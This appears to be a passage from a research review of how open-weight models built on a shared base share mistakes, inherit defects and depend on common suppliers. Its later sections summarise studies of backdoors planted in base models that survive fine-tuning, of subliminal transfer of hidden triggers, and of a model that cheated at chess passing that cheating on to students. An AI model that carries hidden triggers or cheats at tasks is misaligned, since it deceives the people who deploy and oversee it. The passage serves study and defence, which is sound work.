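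Topic labels are also a coarse measure, since two models could both write about medicine and give opposite advice. Kwon and Zou trained a classifier on the embeddings of the texts, and it identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the right model 49.6% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This suggests that models in the same family do differ, but it often takes more than one text to tell them apart.

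### Why siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent

Laufer and colleagues compared metadata, not outputs, and found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. They suggest that fine-tunes change in a common direction.

A little geometry shows what this means. Suppose we describe each model by a point. Let c be the distance from the base to the average of its derivatives, and let σ² be the average squared distance of the derivatives from that average. Then, on average,

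squared distance from a derivative to its base = c² + σ²,

squared distance between two siblings = 2σ².

Siblings are closer to each other than to their base whenever c² is greater than σ², meaning the change they share is larger than the changes that set them apart. For example, if the average squared distance is 10 to the base and 6 between siblings, then σ² is 3 and c² is 7, so 70% of the average squared distance from the base comes from change common to all the derivatives.

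Some of the metadata changes that fine-tunes share come from how the models are documented. Documentation gets shorter from parent to child, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Fine-tunes also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Two models can therefore have similar metadata because their uploaders used the same software, even if their outputs differ. The average across sibling pairs also mostly reflects the most popular bases, because a model with 500 fine-tunes contributes 124,750 pairs and a model with two contributes one.

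The same pattern could still exist in behaviour. Removing refusals and turning a pretrained model into an assistant are both common changes. If most changes are of these kinds, derivatives could behave very differently from their base but much like each other, which would give users little choice.

None of the studies above ran a large sample of public derivatives of one base on the same prompts. Such a study would be practical. Researchers could choose a popular base, such as Qwen3-8B, and draw 200 of its fine-tunes, adapters and merges at random. They would need to look for derivatives whose uploaders had not declared a parent, and could use quantized copies of the base to measure how much answers change when nobody intends them to. With 500 prompts and five answers to each prompt from each model, the study would produce 500,000 answers, about twice as many as Kwon and Zou collected.

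The prompts would have to cover style, refusals, values, knowledge and errors separately, since the experiments above suggest that c² and σ² would differ greatly between them. The researchers would also have to run each derivative with both its own chat template and a common one, because removing the template was enough to change what Kwon and Zou's models wrote. They would need a group of unrelated models for comparison. It would also be worth calculating the results both with every derivative counted equally and with each weighted by its downloads, in case hardly anyone uses the unusual models.

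## Whether models with a common base make the same mistakes

Light fine-tuning preserves many of a base model's habits, such as the metaphors it uses most often. If it also preserves the base model's mistakes, two companies that build on the same model will fail many of the same people. Most researchers have tested this only indirectly, by comparing models from the same company or with the same design. Many of those models don't share any weights.

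An appendix to *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives a theoretical account of how sharing a base affects the chance that two models fail on the same case. For a single case, such as one patient's symptoms, let q be the chance that a derivative of a particular base gets it wrong. If two companies separately fine-tune the same base, the chance that both fail is the average of q² over all the bases they might have chosen. If they use separately trained bases, it is the square of the average q. The difference between the two is the variance of q, so sharing a base never makes it less likely that both fail.

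Suppose derivatives of half the available bases get the case wrong 20% of the time, and derivatives of the other half never do. With separate bases, two companies both get it wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. With a shared base, they both get it wrong (0.2² + 0²)/2 = 2% of the time. For three companies, the figures are 0.1% and 0.4%. But if derivatives of every base got the case wrong 10% of the time, sharing a base would make no difference.

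The harm from a shared base therefore depends on how much bases differ. If models converge whatever their base, as the third position holds, relying on one base adds little risk because the alternatives make the same mistakes. When a mistake does come from the base, redoing only the fine-tuning generally won't fix it.

### The first experiments, on CLIP and RoBERTa

Bommasani and colleagues ran the first direct tests of the component-sharing hypothesis in their 2022 paper. They began with shared training data, using records of German loans and answers to a US census survey. Simple models learned different tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job and whether they have health insurance. The researchers trained the models either all on data from the same people or each on its own sample of the same size. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but models trained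 on the same people's data were generally wrong about the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

The researchers then tested shared models. For images, they used CLIP, which had learned from pictures and text on the web, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One model had to detect earrings and another necklaces, so a joint failure was a photograph that both got wrong. They built these pairs of models in three ways. They trained some from scratch on CelebA, with CLIP's design but random starting weights. For others, they froze CLIP and trained only a simple classifier on its output, a method called linear probing. For the rest, they fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights.

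For text, they used the language model RoBERTa on four tasks, including sorting film reviews and detecting hate speech. Besides probes and full fine-tuning, they tried BitFit, which trains only the constants that each layer adds to its results.

| How the researchers made the models | Base weights left unchanged | Result on images | Result on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | No base | Most homogeneous | Not tested |
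| Linear probe | 100% | Second | Most homogeneous |
| BitFit | 99.92% | Not tested | About the same as full fine-tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | Least homogeneous | About the same as BitFit |

The component-sharing hypothesis predicts that the probes will be the most homogeneous and the models trained from scratch the least. As predicted, the probes were more homogeneous than the fine-tuned models on both images and text. But on images, the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, contrary to the hypothesis.

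Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the peculiarities of CelebA, their only training data, while CLIP's much broader training protected its derivatives from this. If so, the models without a shared base still shared an important influence, and the experiment compared the effect of a common base with the effect of common training data.

The text results fit the hypothesis better, but they are weaker evidence. The four tasks used different texts, so the researchers couldn't check whether the models failed on the same ones. They could only compare failure rates between texts about men and texts about women. They also had no models built without RoBERTa for comparison.

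I think the most important gap is that neither experiment used a second base. To learn whether developers should build on several bases, researchers would have to compare a pair of CLIP derivatives with a pair made up of one CLIP derivative and one derivative of a rival model.

The experiments also differ from current practice, which makes their results hard to apply today. The models chose between a few labels, whereas people now mostly fine-tune models that write text. The models in each group did different jobs, but the worry about chatbots is that several products will answer the same question wrongly. Chatbot developers also rarely train only a linear probe.

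BitFit changed fewer than one in a thousand of RoBERTa's weights, yet the resulting models were no more homogeneous than fully fine-tuned ones. The share of weights that two derivatives have in common is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes they share. A small LoRA adapter might make a model's mistakes differ from those of other derivatives of the same base as much as full fine-tuning does, though the experiment did not test LoRA.

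### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide much larger samples because they record many models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used data on 349 open-weight models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which answered 12,032 questions, and 71 models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which answered 14,042. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much agreement on wrong answers rises when two models share a characteristic.

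| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if they chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by having the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Added if both models are more accurate than average by one standard deviation | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

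The last row adds up the regression's three terms for accuracy. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company with the same architecture would agree about 14 points more than an otherwise similar pair that shares neither.

Models with the same architecture don't necessarily share a base, so the figure for architecture doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base model, although the researchers sometimes describe it that way. Their appendix lists each model's architecture as the name of a software class, such as LlamaForCausalLM, which is the code that loads and runs the model. Anyone can train a new model from random weights and run it with Llama's code.

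Models in the same class on the list don't always share a base. The Llama class includes DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model, 01.AI's Yi-1.5 models and most of the Falcon3 models from the United Arab Emirates, though none of these is a Meta model. The Qwen2 class covers Alibaba's models from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, in sizes from 3 billion to 111 billion parameters, which can't all have come from one set of weights. The list also puts models with the same base in different classes. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium has its own class, but three models with "Phi-3-medium" in their names are in Mistral's.

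The 7.6 points are therefore an average over true siblings together with separately trained models from one family and models that only run on the same code. The figure for siblings alone is probably higher. Siblings usually have the same number of parameters, and the regression counts the effect of similar size separately (agreement falls by 2.2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size). The figure for companies may also include some of the effect of common descent, because the researchers took up to five models from each person who fine-tunes other people's models, and several of those people appear to have uploaded models that are close variants of one another.

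The regression seems to treat the 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models as independent observations. If so, its margins of error are also too narrow, because each model appears in 348 pairs and one unusual model can affect all of them. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but it makes them less certain than the reported margin of about 0.1 points for architecture implies.

On HELM, when Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which can process images, and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 60% for the average pair of models. The researchers say this is what one would expect if Meta built the first on the second. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed even more often, at 99.87%, but the researchers know of no publicly stated connection between them. If the two are related, counting pairs like this as unrelated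 would make the unrelated models in such studies look more alike than they are.

### Accuracy and shared mistakes

More accurate models give the same wrong answers more often, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend using a different measure.

Weak models get many questions wrong by guessing, so their wrong answers vary. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions, and the ones they still miss have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 5% of questions, two perfect models will be marked wrong on exactly those questions and will give the same answer to each. All of their apparent mistakes would then be shared, even though both models answered every question correctly.

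These reasons could explain much of the link, but researchers haven't established how much. It is also possible that the strongest models really have more in common, because their developers compete for the same data and copy one another's methods.

The link between accuracy and agreement also shrinks when the measure includes how often models fail together as well as what they answer. In a second analysis, the researchers used every question that at least one of the two models got wrong. High accuracy in both models then added 2.2 points of agreement on Hugging Face instead of 5.0, and 8.0 on HELM instead of 13.6. Sharing an architecture still added 7.7 points, and coming from the same company added 7.9. Common origins seem to matter more relative to accuracy than the main result suggests.

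Better models can agree on a larger share of their mistakes and still share fewer mistakes in total. Suppose two weak models both fail on the same 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 42% of those. They share a mistake on 12.6% of all questions. If two strong models both fail on the same 8% and give the same wrong answer to 70% of those, they share a mistake on 5.6%. Users are better off with the strong models, though someone who checks one strong model's answer against another will catch a smaller proportion of the errors.

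This is a problem for people who use one model to grade another. When the researchers used a model's answers in place of the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. Some judges overrated models from their own company in particular.

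### Hiring with the same model or with different ones

The same paper tests how shared mistakes would affect job applicants. The researchers had 20 language models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 real CVs fitted 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants on their own list.

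If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same language model, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore removes most of the exclusion that a single model causes, but not all of it.

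The researchers also simulated firms that each used a random model from the same company, and firms that used only the newest model from each company. Both arrangements excluded somewhat more people than a free choice among all 20 models, but these differences were small compared with the gap between any of the three arrangements and a single shared model. This agrees with the regression for the same CVs, in which whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference to how similarly they misjudged applicants.

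Models from one company often have different sizes and separate pretraining, so they may share less than two fine-tunes of the same weights do. The single-company result therefore does not show that building on a common base is nearly harmless. Firms with their own derivatives of one base would presumably exclude a share of applicants between the single-model and single-company results, which are far apart.

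The 20% is not all due to error either. All the firms had the same vacancy, and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it. A fairer test would count only qualified applicants whom every firm rejected.

In a second simulation, each of 30 firms hired one of the 60 applicants, so half the applicants went without a job however the firms chose. The results mostly matched Peng and Garg's theory, though this is less surprising because both of them also worked on this study. When all firms used one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs at firms they had ranked higher. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired if the firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely if the firms chose at random.

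Among the arrangements that used language models, firms hired the weakest people when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They hired the strongest people with the newest models rather than the most varied selection, even though the newest models made more similar mistakes. A firm can therefore benefit more from using a more accurate model than from using a different model from its competitors.

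### Writing habits as a predictor of shared failure

Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write similarly also make the same mistakes. They applied their compression measure to 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science, and scored each pair of models on their shared mistakes, adjusting for chance.

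Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes. The average correlation was −0.216 (margin of error −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how much their answers differed in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. Unlike the leaderboard regression, this analysis accounted for each model appearing in many pairs.

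The score for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. The score barely changed with similarity in meaning, as measured by embeddings. It was 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

Pairs of models whose writing differs more tend to share fewer mistakes, but the relationship is weak. The correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. The result also depends on correcting for how often each answer uses each byte. Without that correction, the relationship reverses, and pairs whose writing differs more share slightly more mistakes (a correlation of 0.10 after adjusting for accuracy). Tieman and Markou say this reversal shows why the correction is needed.

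The study contains very little about derivatives. A figure caption refers to 700 "non-sibling" pairs, and 38 models make 703 pairs, so at most three pairs were siblings. The paper doesn't define "sibling", but the 38 entries include two configurations of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, so the word may mean one model with different settings. The list also includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek built on Meta's weights, but the main analysis doesn't separate pairs by ancestry.

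Extending the method to derivatives would be easy, since it needs only the text that models produce. If it worked on them, a company could estimate whether two commercial products would make the same mistakes without knowing which base model either was built on.

### Models from the same family

Several other studies compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results, question by question, averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Grouping the models by their errors alone roughly recovered the families.

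If the influences on a model's results simply add up, these correlations can be read as shares of the variation in those results. About 53% is common to all the models, 14% is common to the family, and 33% belongs to the individual model. The common part overstates how far the models share faults, because it also reflects how hard some questions are. The family's 14% is closer to what a developer could avoid by choosing a model from another family.

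Even a modest tendency for related models to make the same mistakes can matter when models vote on an answer. If five of eight models come from one family and share a mistake, they outvote the other three. *Hidden Clones* identifies this as the main cause of cases in which a majority of models is confidently wrong.

Unlike *Hidden Clones*, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) adjusted for the estimated ability of each of its 24 models and the estimated difficulty of each question, then compared the errors that remained. Of the 276 possible pairs of models, a Phi pair had the most similar errors and a Llama pair the second most similar. This is good evidence that question difficulty doesn't fully explain the family effect, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers examined families only after seeing the data. They also counted a question as correct only if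 a model answered it correctly with the options in all four orders. When they scored more leniently, the broader analysis supported no conclusion.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, and found that models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other pairs. In four sets of results, errors had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between two different models and 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model. As with Spiro's forecasting correlations, a weakness is that both errors are measured against the same true answer. That affects all pairs, so it shouldn't hide a large difference between same-family pairs and others.

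Averaging didn't help much either. If 15 models had independent biases, averaging them should shrink the bias by a factor of about 3.9. In three of the four sets of results, the bias hardly shrank. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain this. For rough estimates, then, small models seem to share their errors mainly with all other small models, so switching families would help little.

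*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* addresses the question about derivatives more directly because it uses models' recorded ancestry rather than their family. Its researchers, from the Japanese company NEC, collected results for up to 2,934 Hugging Face models on about 21,000 test questions and tried to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Their simplest method averages the results of the model's close relatives. If three of four relatives answered a question correctly, the method predicts a 75% chance that the model will too.

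A more elaborate version combines ancestry with each model's own record. The correlation between its predictions and actual performance was up to 7 to 10 percentage points higher than for methods that ignore ancestry. One of those methods used each model's architecture and size, so ancestry seems to add information that these don't provide. The study shows that derivatives tend to succeed and fail where their relatives do. It doesn't measure how often two siblings share a mistake, because its predictions don't separate errors from correct answers, or siblings from parents.

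### Holding the base fixed

To isolate the effect of the base, researchers would need to fine-tune each of several base models on each of several datasets. Four bases and five datasets would give 20 models and 190 pairs. Of these pairs, 40 would share only a base, 30 would share only a dataset, and 120 would share neither. Comparing the 40 with the 120 would show how much a shared base adds to the overlap in mistakes, and comparing the 30 with the 120 would show how much shared fine-tuning data add.

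Work from 2026 only partly addresses whether models with a common base make the same mistakes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest in design, with sixteen models made from four pretrained ones, but it studies which prompts get past a model's safeguards, not mistakes of fact.

*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) examined how fine-tuning corrects a base model's errors. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP for a task, such as recognising aircraft, and then made two versions that each kept only some of the changes. One kept the changes to part of the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, and the other kept the changes to the layers in between. On aircraft, both versions corrected the same 25% of the original model's errors, compared with about 14% expected if the corrections were independent.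 The overlap was larger than chance in all five tests, but sometimes only slightly.

Some of the base's errors therefore seem easier to correct than others, regardless of which weights are changed. If that is also true of separate derivatives, they would tend to keep the same hard-to-correct errors. However, the two versions came from a single round of training on the same data, so they were more likely to share errors than two companies' models would be.

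*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found something similar for factual knowledge in language models. It measured how simply each base model internally represented 17 kinds of relation between facts before fine-tuning. The simpler the representation, the better the model generalised about that kind of fact afterwards. The average correlation across models was 0.86 or 0.87 in each of three separate fine-tuning runs, so properties of the base largely determined where fine-tuning would generalise well. The study doesn't report whether models from the separate runs made the same individual mistakes.

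Nobody has measured how much more often models make the same mistakes because they share a base. The closest figure for open-weight language models is the 7.6 percentage points for architecture, but that is an estimate for models that run on the same code. The other results range from rough estimates with no detectable family effect to 97% agreement on wrong answers between two Llama models.

This range makes sense because derivatives differ so much in how far they depart from their base. A quantized copy is at one extreme. In the tests of Llama2-70b at 4 bits, at most 8% of answers flipped, about half of them from wrong to right. If the original got 30% of questions wrong, a copy like that would correct about 4 of every 30 mistakes and keep the other 26. At the other extreme, a company might retrain a model so thoroughly on its own data that it shares only slightly more mistakes with other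 derivatives of the same base than with unrelated models. Most fine-tunes lie in between, and the existing data don't show where.

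## What a defect in one base model, or its withdrawal, would affect

When derivatives share everyday mistakes, the harm accumulates gradually through individual wrong answers. A serious fault in a popular base model, or a decision by the company that supplies it, could affect thousands of derivatives at once. Reliability engineers have long studied this kind of event in industrial plants and have a simple way to calculate how much it matters.

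### Common-cause failure

Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, define a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time because of a shared cause. A coupling factor is something the items have in common that exposes them all to that root cause. If damp air makes all the gas detectors in a room unreliable, the humidity is the root cause and the shared location is the coupling factor. Other typical coupling factors are shared design, software and maintenance staff. For derivatives, the coupling factors include the base model, the developer that supplies it and the website that hosts it.

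The beta-factor model is one of the oldest ways to calculate the effect. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt it to control software in nuclear plants. If each system fails with probability Q, the model splits this into

Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q,

where βQ is the chance of a failure that strikes every system at once and (1 − β)Q is the chance of a separate failure.

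Suppose five companies each run a system that fails 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or one time in 10 billion. If β is 0.1, shared causes bring down all five with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one time in 1,000. Adding more systems barely reduces the risk. The chance of joint failure is about 1.08 in 1,000 with two systems and still 1 in 1,000 with a hundred.

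Nobody knows what β is for derivatives. Even for conventional software, Shorthill and colleagues had so little data on shared failures that they relied on engineers' scores for things like testing and diversity. They started from a scoring table for hardware, in which β ranges from 0.001 to 0.3, and raised the upper limit to 0.999 for software because identical copies of a program share nearly all their faults. Derivatives probably vary across most of that wider range, with values of β near the top for quantized copies and much lower for heavily retrained models. But even if β were only 0.001, all five systems would fail together one time in 100,000, which is 100,000 times as often as if they were independent.

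The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every system. Shorthill and colleagues point out that a software defect does nothing until some condition triggers it. Two derivatives could share a hidden defect, but only one might ever receive the input that triggers it.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Kapoor and colleagues' comparison with Spectre and Meltdown is useful because these two processor flaws show when a choice of suppliers helps. Researchers disclosed both in January 2018. The flaws arise from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by carrying out instructions before determining whether they are needed. A malicious program could exploit this to read other programs' data, including passwords.

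Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, so an organisation that also used AMD's had some protection. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM because all three companies had adopted the same technique, so buying from several suppliers did little to protect against it. Similarly, using several base models protects against a fault particular to one of them, but not against a fault that comes from methods or data common to all developers.

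Software companies sent updates for the flaws to most affected computers, although some updates slowed the machines and Spectre was hard to eliminate without new chip designs. Open-weight models have no comparable system for updates, so a defect in a base model would probably be harder to fix.

### Faults that derivatives inherit

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether image models with a common base share security weaknesses (*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, 2025). They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public base models on four datasets, either retraining all the weights or training only the final layers. In about 20,000 comparisons, they checked whether images altered to mislead one model also misled another built on the same base.

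The weaknesses largely carried over when only the final layers had changed. They carried over much less between siblings when the target's developer had retrained all the weights, and less on specialised sets of pet and flower photographs than on general images. Similarly, in Bommasani and colleagues' CLIP experiments, models that kept the base frozen shared more failures than fully fine-tuned ones.

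In a further test with one base, an attacker who knew only the base did about as well as one who had a sibling model trained in almost exactly the same way as the target. A company that keeps its data and training methods secret may therefore gain little protection if outsiders can work out which base it used. But Arakelyan and colleagues compared only models that shared a base, so their results don't show how much worse the problem is than among unrelated models.

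*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses in a public base language model carry over to its fine-tuned derivatives more than weaknesses in unrelated base models do.

Someone could also deliberately plant a fault in a base model, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Several teams have planted such faults to see whether later training removes them. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the faults survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning a model to sort news articles weakened the fault, but it still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one made from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so a developer who checked only its performance on the new task would have missed the fault. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested two kinds of fault planted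 during pretraining. One survived all the post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, while the other was much weaker.

Whether a planted fault survives therefore depends on the fault and the later training, so developers can't count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove it. These experiments don't show how likely a popular base model is to contain such a fault.

Users have to trust a model's developer even when everything, including the training data, is public. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that the data are too vast for anyone to inspect thoroughly, and that outsiders have no practical way to confirm that a large model's weights came from the published data.

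### Traits that pass between siblings

A fault can also spread from one derivative to another even when the base has no fault. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a "teacher" model instructed to prefer owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student" made from the same base trains on those numbers, which have nothing to do with owls, and afterwards prefers owls too. The preference did not pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student.

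A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the student starts with weights W and the teacher has weights W + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the liking for owls. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

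ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves partly towards it. This is true whatever the input is about, including numbers. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the same change in output may correspond to different changes inside the two models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the student can recover the right preference from the odd patterns in the numbers only if it shares the teacher's internal structures.

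The signal seems to be in a few places in the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports Schrodi and colleagues' finding that the transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these positions out of training mostly prevents the transfer. A filter that searches for words about owls would not find these positions.

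Dubiński and colleagues showed that more worrying traits can be passed on in this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student from the same base on the teacher's number sequences. The student had seen no names and no French, but it answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

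In both experiments, these students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens as well as from its text. Developers who collect only another chatbot's text don't usually have those probabilities. But text alone was enough in a third experiment. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary questions, and after a student was trained on those answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

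The evidence is mixed on whether models must share a base for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, using small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare.

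Number sequences passed on a preference for a chosen animal far more weakly when the teacher and student were different models. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any comparison model had. Among those students, the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every comparison model, and their chance of naming the animal typically rose by 0.8 points.

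In a second setting, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for ordinary text. Pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage, and preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the probabilities included those for animal names, so the training signal was at least partly related to the trait. When Tang and colleagues excluded the names in one test between two sizes of Pythia, the effect almost disappeared.

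A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference when the only link between two models is unrelated text. Developers have reason to be careful about training on text from a sibling, even text that looks harmless. Generating the data with a model from another family should reduce the risk. A popular base also creates more opportunities for the effect, since more of the AI-written text available for training comes from siblings.

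### Why a fix upstream does not reach existing copies

A major advantage of open weights is that nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, but this also makes defects difficult to correct. If IBM finds a defect in a Granite model and publishes a corrected version, every existing copy and derivative still has the defect.

Zingg and colleagues give several reasons why fixes don't spread. Ordinary software has app stores and automatic updates, but models have no established channel for sending changes to existing users. Someone who runs a model offline may never hear about the problem. The fix may also fail, because cheap methods such as further fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault better. The only way to be certain is to retrain the model from scratch, which few developers would do for each fault.

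Derivatives are harder still to fix. Suppose the developer corrects a base by changing its weights from W to W + F. A company that fine-tuned the old version has W + Δ. It could add the correction to get

W + Δ + F,

but the developer designed F for the original weights. The company's own changes might undo the correction, or the correction might damage what the company taught the model. The safer course is to repeat the fine-tuning on W + F and test the result again, provided that the company still has its data. An adapter is easier to move to the corrected base because it is a separate file, though its owner should still check that it works. In a family tree with several generations, each owner along the line has to act before the correction reaches the models at the end.

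Some owners also have little reason to update their copies. With most software, a security update protects the person who installs it. But Zingg and colleagues note that when someone uses an unsafe model to harm other people, the victims never used the model and the attacker has every reason to keep the old version. Careful users can therefore update their copies without making the public safer.

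### When a developer stops or changes its releases

If a developer stops releasing open weights, its existing models continue to work, but their users get no new versions and no one is responsible for correcting the current ones. Zingg and colleagues expect such models to become outdated as others improve, so a country that depends on another country's open models isn't fully independent.

Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had launched Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models. In August the company released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times. People who built products on Llama can keep their products, but anyone who wants a newer base from Meta has to switch to a different series of models and repeat their fine-tuning. A fault discovered now in a popular Llama model could remain in a very large number of copies.

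A similar change at Alibaba would affect more new projects, because Qwen is the starting point for most new derivatives of leading language models. Alibaba has not withdrawn its open models, but TNW reports that it wants to charge the heaviest users. Any new terms would normally apply only to later releases, as people who already have a model received it under the old licence.

Developers can probably cope with losing a supplier, since most have already moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen. Anyone starting a new project can choose whichever base model is best at the time. Switching is harder for a company with a finished product, and developers who need a very large model have fewer options.

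### Dependence on one website

Derivatives of different base models can still depend on the same host, Hugging Face. In September 2026, TNW reported that Nvidia had confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep the site open. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run AI models, so it has an interest in many models being available. But it also develops its own models, which may give it a reason to favour some models over others. The promise is reassuring, but future management could change the rules for hosting, searching or downloading.

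An outage at the hosting site would do less damage than one at a closed provider, because models that people have already downloaded would continue to run. Products that fetch their model from the site each time they start would stop working. Keeping a local copy prevents this, and other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, already host many of the same models.

Tampering could be more serious. Zingg and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter a model and redistribute it under the original name. They also cite research that found malicious code in some of the files that accompany models on sites like Hugging Face. If an attacker replaced the official copy of a popular base model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would get the altered version. Attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, though this is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

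Users can check whether a file has been altered by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. Any change to the file produces a different hash. This works best if the developer also publishes the hash somewhere other than the download site, since an attacker who controls that site could change both the file and the hash. The check doesn't help if the fault was already in the developer's own version.

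### Scrutiny, and the comparison with closed models

Supporters of open weights can reply that a widely used base model is safer in some ways than one few people use, because more people test it and one correction can help everyone who builds on it afterwards.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each base has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and each of 100 testers has a 1% chance of finding a fault in the base they examine. If everyone uses one base and all 100 testers examine it, they miss the fault 37% of the time. If there are five equally popular bases and 20 testers examine each, they miss a given fault 82% of the time.

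| | One base | Five bases |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users left with an undiscovered fault | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Chance that every user has one | 3.7% | about 4 in a million |

In this example, concentrating on one base more than halves the average harm but makes a disaster that affects everyone about 10,000 times as likely. Whether concentrating is better depends on how much worse it is for every system to fail at once. Simultaneous failure may not matter much for a writing assistant, but it matters a great deal if hospitals use one derivative to check another.

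The calculation also assumes that testers can recognise a fault and that the correction reaches users, and Zingg and colleagues doubt both. They cite research that found no significant difference between open-source and closed software in the number or severity of security flaws, and examples of flaws in public code that nobody noticed for years. Weights are much harder to read than code. However, much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from open-weight models, and that research has also helped them understand closed ones. Scrutiny helps the makers of future models more than it helps people with existing copies.

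A second reply is that users of a closed model also share risks. If the provider has an outage, raises its prices or forbids a certain use, every customer is affected at once, whatever instructions they have given the model. The provider can also change the model without telling anyone. Governments can intervene too. Zingg and colleagues mention that the US government temporarily used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Someone running downloaded weights would have been able to keep using them.

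Although open weights are safer against sudden loss of service, a closed model is safer when someone discovers a dangerous fault after release, provided that the company responds well. The company can replace the model, filter its answers or block a dangerous user, and every customer gets the change immediately.

### What more base models would change

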